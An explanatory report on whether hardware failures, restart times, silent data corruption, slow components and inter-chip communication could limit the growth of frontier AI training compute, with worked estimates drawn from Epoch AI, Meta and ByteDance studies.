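# Could engineering obstacles slow the growth of AI training compute?

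## What sets the size of a training run, and how is its growth projected?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications; FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Training a large language model means showing it text, having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the prediction improves. Adjusting one parameter takes a few additions and multiplications, but the largest models have trillions of parameters, and developers repeat the procedure over trillions of tokens. A single modern chip would need tens of thousands of years to do this, so developers split the run across a cluster of many thousands of networked chips.

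Forecasters follow training compute because it has tracked the abilities of AI systems fairly well. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of training runs, attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. The compute used in the largest runs has grown four to five times a year, and the largest contributor has been the use of more chips in each run. Large clusters are hard to operate because chips fail and wait for data from one another, and new clusters take time to build and debug. Whether these problems could slow the growth depends first on where the growth comes from.

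### Five factors

The size of a run is a product:

C = N × P × U × E × T

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and T the length of the run in seconds from start to finish. U is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training while the run is making progress (engineers often call it MFU, for model FLOP/s utilisation). U is below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. E is effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress. The rest goes on stoppages, restarts and repeating lost work.

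Take 100,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, which supplied most of the capacity in leading clusters by the middle of 2024. Each has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. For utilisation, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assumed an average of 40%. Suppose also that the run makes progress 90% of the time and lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Then

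C = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 0.9 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Running at full speed without interruption, the same chips would have done 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so the run gets 36% of the hardware's theoretical maximum. Because the factors multiply, a fall in utilisation from 40% to 20% reduces compute as much as losing 50,000 chips would, while the owner still pays for all 100,000.

Two of the factors, peak speed and utilisation, depend on more than the chip. Peak speed depends on the number format, because chips multiply shorter numbers faster. Over the past several years developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit arithmetic. Utilisation depends on the software and the model as well as the chips. The Russian news report *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) describes a test in which Nvidia trained a two-trillion-parameter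 model on 12,288 of its GB300 chips and achieved 1.06 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on each, a figure that already combines peak speed and utilisation. With the same model, Nvidia got 1.26 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip on passages of 8,000 tokens and 0.88 × 10¹⁵ on passages of a million.

Researchers outside the developer can also use the formula to estimate a run's compute. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) describes two methods. If the developer publishes the model's design and the amount of training data, a researcher can count the operations directly. Otherwise, the researcher multiplies chips, days and peak speed by a guessed utilisation, which was often 10% in that study. Using the 40% from Pilz and colleagues would give four times as much compute for the same chips and days, which suggests how far off estimates from the second method can be.

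### How fast training compute has grown

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI published the first widely known measurement of growth in training compute in 2018. Using about 15 models, they found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used over 120 models and put the doubling time since 2010 closer to six months, or roughly fourfold growth a year.

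Epoch AI later tripled the number of estimates and found that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by compute when released, the factor was 5.3 over the whole period, but a better description is that growth slowed around 2018 and has been 4.2 times a year since. Frontier language models caught up with the rest of the field around 2020, and their compute then grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI summarized these rates as four to five times a year. Its overview as of September 2026 gives fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

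These rates are less precise than the decimals suggest. Adding two Go-playing systems that Epoch AI excluded as atypical lowers the rate since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3. There is also no agreed cause for the slowdown. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that before 2018 researchers were running small experiments on hardware that could have done far more, while growth beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrive. If that is right, the difficulty of assembling clusters has already slowed growth once.

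### Where the growth came from

When factors multiply, their yearly growth rates also multiply, and one can fit a separate trend to each factor. Epoch AI fitted such trends for the ten largest models at each date since 2018. Pilz and colleagues used a dataset of about 500 large AI clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked among the ten fastest when they opened.

| Growth per year | Training runs since 2018 (Epoch AI) | Leading clusters, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) |
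|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.6× |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.6× |
| Length of run | 1.53× | – |
| Whole | 4.17× (training compute) | 2.5× (peak FLOP/s of cluster) |

On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in training runs, the length of the runs for a third, and chip speed for a little over a quarter. The three rates in the first column multiply to only 3.6 because Epoch AI lacks at least one of the three figures for many models. Among models with all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. Utilisation contributed little, improving by a factor of about 1.1 a year, though Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models. Its breakdown has no separate term for effective training time.

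The two columns agree once longer runs are taken into account. Company-owned clusters, which carry out nearly all the largest runs, grew faster than the government machines in the dataset. Their performance grew by a factor of about 3.0 a year, counting each chip at its fastest number format. Multiplying that by 1.4, the yearly growth in run length that Pilz and colleagues used, gives 4.2, which matches the measured yearly growth of training compute.

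Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity in such clusters, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest runs. Their performance figure is the total advertised peak speed of all the AI chips on one campus, or N × P. A more important limitation than coverage is that this figure doesn't measure how well the chips work together, which is where an engineering difficulty would appear.

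More recent figures for single sites point to faster growth. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives the same rate for the total capacity of AI chips worldwide since 2022, so the largest sites have roughly kept pace with the total.

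Training runs can be much smaller than the capacity of a single site would allow. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the largest company clusters consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs of the time required. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, that is 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the latest estimate for any actual run. Some gap is expected, because companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. But the gap means that we can't tell from the number of installed chips alone whether developers could have used all of them to train one model.

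### Why runs cannot go on getting longer

Run length is the factor with the clearest limit, which is economic. In a separate analysis of 38 leading language models released after 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). It also estimated that longer training accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but that share is based on a rate of 1.53 times a year over the longer period. At 1.4 times a year, with total compute growing fivefold a year, the share would be closer to a fifth.

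A developer who wants to release a model on a given date has to decide when to start. An earlier start gives the chips more time. It also commits the run to the hardware and training methods of that earlier moment, and both improve quickly. Suppose they improve together at a continuous rate g. A run of length L that ends on the release date then yields an amount of useful training proportional to

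L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest at L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central figures are a threefold improvement in algorithms each year and a 1.35-fold improvement in the computing speed that a dollar buys. Together these make 4.05 a year, so g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer with a longer run in mind would do better to wait and start later.

Epoch AI's range for this limit is 6 to 14 months, mostly because nobody knows the pace of algorithmic progress well. Nine months is better read as the length beyond which extending a run stops helping than as a hard limit. On the same formula, a twelve-month run achieves only about 6% less than the optimum, and an eighteen-month run 30% less. The model assumes smooth progress and leaves out budget growth, on the grounds that a developer can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips mid-run.

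If the trend in training time continues, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, longer runs would no longer add to compute growth. To make up for the lost factor of 1.4 a year, the number of chips in a run would have to grow by 2.2 to 2.4 times a year instead of 1.6 to 1.7, and after three years clusters would be 2.7 times as large as they would have been at the old rate. Epoch AI says developers could do this by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several of them. Both are engineering problems, and they would matter more than they have so far once runs stop getting longer.

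### The largest known run

The latest published estimate for the largest run is nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Aatish Bhatia gave the figure in The New York Times in October, and Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’Ai?* (2026) traces it to estimates by Epoch AI. The Italian version of Bhatia's article, Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), also gives figures for OpenAI's earlier models: 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for GPT-1 in 2018, 5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, 2.6 × 10²⁴ for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. From GPT-4 to Astra, training compute grew about threefold a year on average, which is below the fitted trend, but two models from one company are too few to show whether growth has slowed.

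Before Astra, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's overview still ranked it first in September 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The estimate for Astra is just below that threshold.

The evidence for all of this is thin because the companies do not publish details of their training. OpenAI has disclosed mainly the number of chips it used for Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this was its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip) at its Stargate site in Texas. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Nvidia's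 chief executive identifies them as Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and speaks of 400,000 for what comes next. Only Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration, 90 to 120 days, and it cites no source for that figure.

One can put these incomplete details into the formula. A Grace Blackwell chip peaks at roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With 100,000 chips, 40% utilisation and 90% effective training time, a run of 90 to 120 days would use 7 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the published estimate. This only weakly confirms the estimate, because Epoch AI may well have started from the same public statements. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30 to 50% and effective training time from 80 to 95%, the range widens to 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and any use of 8-bit arithmetic would push it higher.

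The calculation also shows that faster chips reduce the number needed. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and he probably had H100s in mind. OpenAI seems to have come close to 10²⁷ FLOP with little more than half that many GPUs. If the reported duration is right, Astra took hardly longer to train than GPT-4, so OpenAI could train for much longer before reaching the nine-month limit.

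Newer models don't always use more training compute. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI correctly expected growth to resume with GPT-6. By late November 2026, the blogger thezvi was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Neither model's training compute is public, so the largest training runs may have passed 10²⁷ FLOP without anyone outside the companies being able to tell.

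### From trend to projection

Researchers usually project growth by plotting the logarithm of training compute against release date, fitting a straight line, and extending it. From a starting point of 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, fourfold annual growth gives 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP four years later, and fivefold growth gives 6.3 × 10²⁹.

Epoch AI tested the method on past models. The largest model of mid-2020 was GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from that point gives 10²⁵ by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, while fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimates for the models released on those dates, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. This is a good fit, but it makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the growth rates came partly from the same years. A forecaster with data only up to 2020 would have had to allow for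 annual growth anywhere from threefold to sevenfold.

Extending a straight line means assuming that the number of chips, their speed, utilisation and training time will each keep growing as before, or that another factor will speed up whenever one stalls. Some of these factors cannot keep growing for long. Utilisation and effective training time are shares, so they cannot exceed 100%. Utilisation that started at 40% and grew by a factor of 1.1 a year would reach 100% in under ten years, and practical limits are well below that. The economic limit caps the length of a run. Sustained growth therefore has to come from faster chips and more of them. Extending their own trends, Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster will have two million chips in 2030.

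Other projections start from inputs. When Epoch AI forecast how many large models developers would release up to 2030, it used investment in the largest run as one input and varied it in a conservative and an aggressive scenario. This makes the assumption about spending explicit. However, the amount of training compute that the spending buys still depends on the same five factors, and forecasters have to assume values for utilisation and effective training time in clusters that do not yet exist.

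The sizes of past training runs already reflect any hardware and network problems their engineers faced, so extending the trend assumes that engineers will keep solving such problems about as fast as clusters grow. Epoch AI recommends projecting growth of four to five times a year only as a baseline, before any adjustment for bottlenecks.

An engineering obstacle here means a difficulty in getting chips to work together on one training run after a developer has bought and powered them. If 100,000 powered chips stand idle because one has failed, that is an engineering obstacle, whereas a finished data centre without electricity is a power shortage. In a projection, an engineering obstacle can appear as a loss of efficiency, a delay or a ceiling. With a loss of efficiency, utilisation or effective training time falls, so the same chips yield less compute. With a delay, the cluster comes into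 productive use later than planned, which also delays the run. A ceiling is a size of run that developers cannot exceed however many chips they add.

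## Do hardware failures stop very large clusters from working?

Hardware failures reduce the time a cluster spends training. The usual estimate is that a chip fails once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of continuous use. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every half hour, and with the standard method of training, each failure stops all of them. Estimates of the share of the cluster's time lost at that size range from about 5% to more than half, mainly because only some include the time it takes to restart the run.

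### Why one failed chip stops all the others

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way each parameter of the model should change. They then add up their gradients over the network and all apply the same change. In synchronous training, the standard method, no chip can start the next step until every chip has finished the current one. A dead chip never delivers its part of the sum, so the others wait. It usually also held part of the model that other chips need, because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory.

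Engineers deal with hardware failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the state of the run. After a failure, they or their software find the faulty machine, replace it with a spare, load the last checkpoint onto all the chips, and redo the work done since that checkpoint.

If each chip fails independently at a rate λ, a cluster of g chips has failures at a rate gλ, and the average interval between them is 1/(gλ). Doubling the number of chips therefore halves the interval. Most calculations take λ from Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. According to *MoFa* (2025), the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. The notes to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* convert this into a rate per chip:

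16,384 chips × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 failures ≈ 50,000 chip-hours per failure

At this rate a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 30 minutes, and one of a million chips every 3 minutes.

The best check on the proportionality is *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2025), which analysed 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Jobs on 8 chips ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 chips ran for 7.9 hours. The first figure is 145 times the second, compared with the 128 times that strict proportionality predicts. The proportionality held up to about 4,000 chips, the largest jobs in the data.

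The rate is much less stable. One of the two clusters had nearly three times as many failures per server as the other, and over a year its rate moved between 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A few bad servers also caused a disproportionate share of the failures. After Kokolis and colleagues found and removed 40 servers that kept failing, the share of large jobs that failed fell from 14% to 4%. So λ depends partly on how well the operator maintains the cluster.

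### The cost of saving checkpoints

Frequent checkpoints take time to write, while rare ones mean more repeated work after each failure. Epoch AI modelled this trade-off. Let c be the time that the run loses in writing one checkpoint, and t the interval between checkpoints. Writing then takes up a share c/t of the time. Failures arrive at the rate gλ, and each destroys half an interval's work on average, or t/2. The share of time lost is

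L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

The derivative, −c/t² + gλ/2, is zero at the best interval:

t = √(2c/gλ)

At that interval the two losses are equal and their total is L = √(2cgλ), which grows only with the square root of the cluster's size.

For Llama 3, a checkpoint contains three numbers of four bytes each for every parameter, or 4.86 terabytes. Meta's storage could write two terabytes a second, so c, the time to save a checkpoint, is about 2.4 seconds. With 16,384 chips, the best interval between checkpoints is just under 4 minutes, and 2.1% of the time is lost. Extending the formula to larger clusters gives a loss of 5% at 100,000 chips and 16% at a million.

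Epoch AI sets the critical size at the point where failures arrive as fast as the cluster can write checkpoints. With c at 2.5 seconds, this happens at about 70 million chips. The simple formula breaks down there, since several failures can fall between two checkpoints. A more exact version in the same article gives the length of the run, relative to a run without interruptions, as

(e^(gλt) − 1)/(gλt) + c/t

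At the critical size the best this can be is 2.7, so the cluster would make progress 37% of the time.

Keeping checkpoints in the memory of other chips raises the critical cluster size to about 560 million chips. Each chip takes 0.32 seconds to send its 4 gigabytes of state to four others at 50 gigabytes a second. If a chip fails, its replacement can copy the state from any of those four.

Epoch AI then lets the model grow along with the cluster and calculates critical sizes of 94 billion chips and more. This calculation is wrong because its formula for model size multiplies the number of chips by their operations per second but leaves out the number of seconds in the run. For 16,384 chips, the formula gives a model of about 260 million parameters, but Meta trained one with 405 billion on that many chips. Including the seconds in a 90-day run lowers the 94 billion figure to a little over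 30 million, which is still far above the two million chips that Pilz and colleagues project for the leading cluster in 2030.

More recent engineering supports the view that saving checkpoints slows training very little. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies the state of the run to other machines after every step, while the network is idle. On up to 16,384 chips, each checkpoint held up training for at most 0.04 seconds and slowed the run by less than 0.9%.

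### Meta's experience with 100,000 chips

The most detailed account of a much larger cluster, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It reports that a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs achieved 95 to 97% effective training time with ordinary restarts. Hardware caused 78% of the job's interruptions, most often through faults in the chips' memory. But at 100,000 GPUs, the paper puts the interval between failures at 18 minutes, and a restart still took up to 10 minutes after considerable work to shorten it. That leaves as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

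This percentage depends heavily on the failure rate, and Meta's measurements of that rate differ from one another. The table applies five measured or estimated rates to a cluster of 100,000 chips, assuming eight chips to a server and a 10-minute restart after each failure.

| Origin of the failure rate | Chip-hours per failure | Interval at 100,000 chips | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
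| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 50,000 | 30 min | 67% |
| Kokolis and colleagues, less reliable cluster | 30,000 | 18 min | 44% |
| Kokolis and colleagues, more reliable cluster | 82,000 | 49 min | 80% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 chips | 83,000 | 50 min | 80% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 chips | 30,000 | 18 min | 44% |

Salpekar and colleagues do not explain why a chip in the larger cluster would fail almost three times as often as one in their 32,000-chip job. This may be partly because new hardware tends to fail more often in its first months. They also describe the 18-minute interval between failures as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. If the larger cluster became as reliable as the smaller one, the same slow restarts would take up 20% of its time instead of 56%. However, the calculation leaves out the work the chips must repeat after each restart,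 so with failures every 18 minutes, the share of time left for new training would be somewhat below 44%.

### Where the two estimates part

The 70-million-chip threshold is based on comparing the interval between failures with the few seconds needed to write a checkpoint. Meta's loss comes from the minutes it takes to get the whole cluster running again.

Epoch AI did estimate the recovery time for Llama 3. It put it at about 5 minutes, because 128 groups of chips would each have to read the full 4.86 terabytes from the same storage. But this estimate never enters L(t) or the thresholds. With a restart time r, the formula becomes

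L(t) = c/t + gλ(t/2 + r)

The added term, gλr, grows in proportion to the size of the cluster, and faster checkpoints don't reduce it. Even if a restart takes only 5 minutes, that is as long as the time between failures in a cluster of about 590,000 chips, which is less than a hundredth of the 70 million.

Kokolis and colleagues had already included restarts in their own formula for effective training time. For a 12,000-chip job on their less reliable cluster, with a 5-minute restart, they found that reaching 90% effective training time would require either checkpoints that take around ten seconds or a more than sixfold drop in the failure rate.

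Restarts are slow because they involve several tasks, some of which take longer as the cluster grows. Salpekar and colleagues measured these tasks at Meta. Finding a replacement for a failed machine took up to 5 minutes when the whole training job went back to the scheduler, though keeping spare machines on standby removed most of that delay. Reopening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, nearly twelve times as long for six times as many GPUs. Loading the checkpoint and starting the software took about the same time at every size. The first training step after a restart took up to several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software had to compile code and fetch data again. These times are noisy because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the large tests.

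Better software has already made restarts much faster. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites an earlier measurement in which opening the connections among 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. Meta's modified software does this in 17 seconds for eight times as many GPUs. At ByteDance, restarting a job from scratch after a code change took 454 seconds on 2,048 chips and 768 seconds on 16,384. Wan and colleagues cut these times to 46 and 65 seconds by leaving the machines in place and replacing only the code. But even the shorter times rise with scale, and they would have to halve each time the number of chips doubles to keep the share of time lost to restarts constant.

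### A million chips with the same restart time

Suppose that a cluster of a million chips could restart in the same 10 minutes as Meta's. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the interval is 3 minutes, so on average three more chips would fail before a restart was complete. The run would not stop altogether, because failures come at random and there would be occasional longer gaps. At any given moment the run makes progress only if no chip has failed in the last r minutes. For random failures the probability of this is

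E = e^(−gλr)

if we ignore the cost of checkpoints and repeated work. With r at 10 minutes, effective training time is 72% at 100,000 chips and 3.6% at a million. The cluster with ten times the chips would do half as much training. (For Meta's 18-minute interval the formula gives 57%, which is higher than 44% because a failure during a restart costs less than a full 10 minutes.)

A cluster of g chips does useful work in proportion to g × e^(−gλr), where λ is the failure rate per chip and r is the time to recover from each failure. This is greatest at g = 1/(λr), which is 300,000 chips at the Llama 3 failure rate and 180,000 at the rate Meta gives for its larger cluster. Adding chips beyond that size would slow the run down. With ordinary restarts, hardware failures therefore limit the useful size of a cluster, and the limit is not far above the size of today's largest runs. To keep effective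 training time at 90%, a million-chip cluster would have to recover from each failure in 19 seconds, about the length of one training step.

### Restarting only the affected part

Meta's answer was to stop restarting the whole cluster. Its test run had 12 replicas, each a complete copy of the model spread over 8,192 chips and trained on its own share of the text. The chips within a replica depend on one another throughout a step, but the replicas only need to exchange gradients. After a failure, the redesigned system goes through these stages:

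1. Chips that are waiting for a gradient from the failed replica stop waiting after 60 seconds, the length of three normal steps.
2. In each surviving replica, one chip checks whether all the others completed the exchange of gradients. If they did, the replica updates the model. Otherwise it discards the gradients and tries the step again.
3. The surviving replicas form a new group and carry on without the failed one. Ordinary processors manage the changing connections, because GPUs handle that sort of branching logic badly, but the GPUs still move the data.
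4. The failed replica receives a replacement server and restarts in the background.
5. When it is ready, it copies the current state of the model from the healthy replicas while they compute the next step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero and receives the sum of the others' gradients. Applying this sum puts it in the same state as the rest, and all 12 replicas continue together.

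The last stage works because a replica returning to training needs only the result of the steps it missed. In most replicated computer systems, a copy that has fallen behind must redo the work it missed, or the others must wait for it.

Salpekar and colleagues tried this once at full scale, on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. Without failures the redesign cost no speed. When they shut down one replica, the whole cluster stalled for about 3 minutes, twice as long as they had expected. A mechanism that prevents sudden changes in power consumption had added 45 seconds, and a software bug another 45. The replica's return caused a further stall of about 100 seconds. They found remedies for the first two problems and calculated with a total stall of 3 minutes per failure. In every 18 minutes the cluster then has 8 minutes with all replicas, 3 minutes of standstill and 7 minutes with 11 replicas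 out of 12:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

Their printed formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, evidently a misprint, since 11/18 would give 68%. More importantly, they had not yet repeated the test with the remedies in place. With the stalls they measured, effective training time is about 72%, still a large improvement on 44%.

The redesign would need further work before it could run a million chips. With a failure every 3 minutes, a 3-minute stall each time would leave the cluster idle for most of the day. Missing replicas would matter less than at 100,000 chips. A million chips would form 122 replicas of the same size. With 10-minute repairs, three or four would be missing at any moment, a loss of under 3%. If engineers could shorten the stall to 20 seconds, effective training time would be about 87%.

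The 60-second wait is an obvious first thing to shorten. Meta has a diagnostic tool that can examine a job running on 32,000 GPUs in under 5 seconds. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time, though those jobs used only hundreds of GPUs.

Another approach avoids the stall by duplicating work. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that each group of chips also process some of the other groups' data, so that when a machine fails, its contribution already exists elsewhere. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40 to 50% compared with conventional replication. It requires two to three times as much computation, so it is attractive only where restarts would otherwise take up most of the run.

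Google has also reported that its training system for Gemini 2.5 continues on fewer chips after a local failure, without giving details.

### Does the model suffer?

The redesigned system recovers faster, but it could produce a worse model because each update uses less text when a replica is missing. Salpekar and colleagues used 256 H100s to test this. They trained models with 3 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) on 500 billion tokens and removed one or more replicas at a time. In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas at once, twice in 11,000 steps, for 4,000 steps each time.

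Both the prediction error and the scores on four sets of test questions fluctuated more when replicas were missing, but by the end there was no visible difference from an undisturbed run. Making each update smaller, in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy replicas, smoothed out the fluctuations.

The researchers concede that extrapolating from 256 GPUs to 98,000, and from 3 billion active parameters to several trillion, is open to question. They call it standard practice, because almost nobody can afford to compare several runs at full size. The failures in the harshest test also differed from those in a real cluster, which, at one failure every 18 minutes, would lose a replica for about 30 of every 54 steps. The test's absences were far longer but far rarer. The result makes serious damage unlikely but does not rule it out for the largest models.

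### Wrong results without an error message

In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, so it is harder to notice than a chip that stops working. The wrong numbers spread to every chip in the run when the chips add up their gradients. Separate replicas don't prevent this, because they exchange gradients too.

Silent corruption is much rarer than ordinary failures. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) cites Meta's figure of six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors including silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring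 parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

Finding the faulty machine is the slow part. ByteDance once needed more than 8 hours of testing to find one, and its engineers report that Nvidia's diagnostic program detects only 70% of such defects. Wan and colleagues therefore automated the search for the hardest cases. Their system arranges the machines in a grid and runs a reduced version of the training job separately on each row, then on each column. The faulty machine is where the failing row and column cross. Only 1.23% of the failures in 19 large jobs required this method. Incidents in which the training error became an invalid number, a common symptom of silent corruption, still took 71 minutes to resolve on average.

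At Llama 3's rate, a cluster of a million chips would have a case of silent corruption every three and a half hours. If each case stopped the whole run for 71 minutes, these stops alone would take up a third of the time. The real loss is probably smaller, because removing a few bad servers can prevent many repeat cases, judging by the seven servers at Meta.

Hardware errors that nobody notices are harder to assess. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 and injected the resulting errors into 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated infrequent errors well, but even moderate error rates in certain circuits and number formats could make training fail completely. The runs averaged an hour and a half of computing time, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a small error that persists for months. Users of Meta's research clusters seldom complained about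 silent corruption, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't establish how often it occurred.

### Parts that slow down

A slow part reduces utilisation because all the other chips keep running but spend more of each step waiting. Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TRANSIT* with 64 H100s in 16 servers. When they cut one server's network connection from 400 to 100 gigabits a second, the whole run slowed to half speed.

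Slowdowns can do more damage than failures because they last longer. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion, and faulty hardware can take even longer to detect. Running at half speed for 72 minutes loses about as much training time as three and a half 10-minute restarts. But slowdowns seem to be uncommon. Of roughly 55,000 incidents in three months of training jobs at ByteDance, 442 (0.8%) were unexplained losses of speed, and 5,506 (9.9%) were jobs that froze without an error message.

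The cause is again hard to find because all the machines slow down together. ByteDance's software compares what the programs on every machine are doing five times, 10 seconds apart, and removes the group of machines that stands out most often. A typical group has eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the loss of the healthy machines because finding the exact faulty one would keep thousands of others waiting. With these methods, a three-month job on 9,600 chips reached an effective training time of up to 97%.

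Ferrero and colleagues propose keeping the slow part in use but sending less data through it. Their software measures each connection's speed during training and recalculates the routes when a connection slows down. In simulations with degraded links, training ran up to five times as fast as with fixed routes, but the physical prototype had only eight GPUs. Neither group reports how many slowdowns occur per chip-hour, so the effect of slowdowns at 100,000 chips is much harder to estimate than the effect of outright failures.

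## Does communication between chips limit how large a run can be?

Chips spend part of every training step sending data to one another. A larger run needs more chips, so each chip does a smaller share of the step, and its arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data it has to send. According to the most detailed estimate, utilisation starts to decline seriously at about 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the size of the largest known run, and runs cannot exceed about 10³¹ FLOP. Both figures depend heavily on the batch size, the number of tokens the chips process between model updates. Later research suggests that batches can be larger than the estimate assumed.

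### Four ways to divide a step

A large language model is a stack of layers, often around a hundred. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens, called activations, by large matrices of parameters. In every training step, the batch goes forward through the layers to produce predictions and then backward to produce gradients. In some models, part of each layer exists in several versions, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. Engineers can divide the layers, the matrices, the batch or the experts across chips, and usually combine several of these methods.

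| Method | What each chip or group holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients for all parameters | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Activations, and their gradients on the way back | At each boundary between groups of layers |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each matrix | Partial results for the chips to add up | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
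| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | The activations of tokens that need another expert | In every layer that has experts |

The methods differ greatly in how much data they move between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, derived formulas for the traffic of each. For example, engineers could train a model with 100 layers and 120 billion parameters on 4,096 chips, with a batch of 4 million tokens. They could divide the run 64 ways by data, 8 ways by layer (pipeline parallelism) and 8 ways by matrix slice (tensor parallelism), as Falcon-180B's developers did. In each step, tensor parallelism would then move about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ numbers, roughly nine times as many as data parallelism (1.5 × 10¹³) and 200 times as many as pipeline parallelism (7 × 10¹¹). This is why engineers normally confine tensor parallelism to chips with the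 fastest links, such as the eight H100s in one server.

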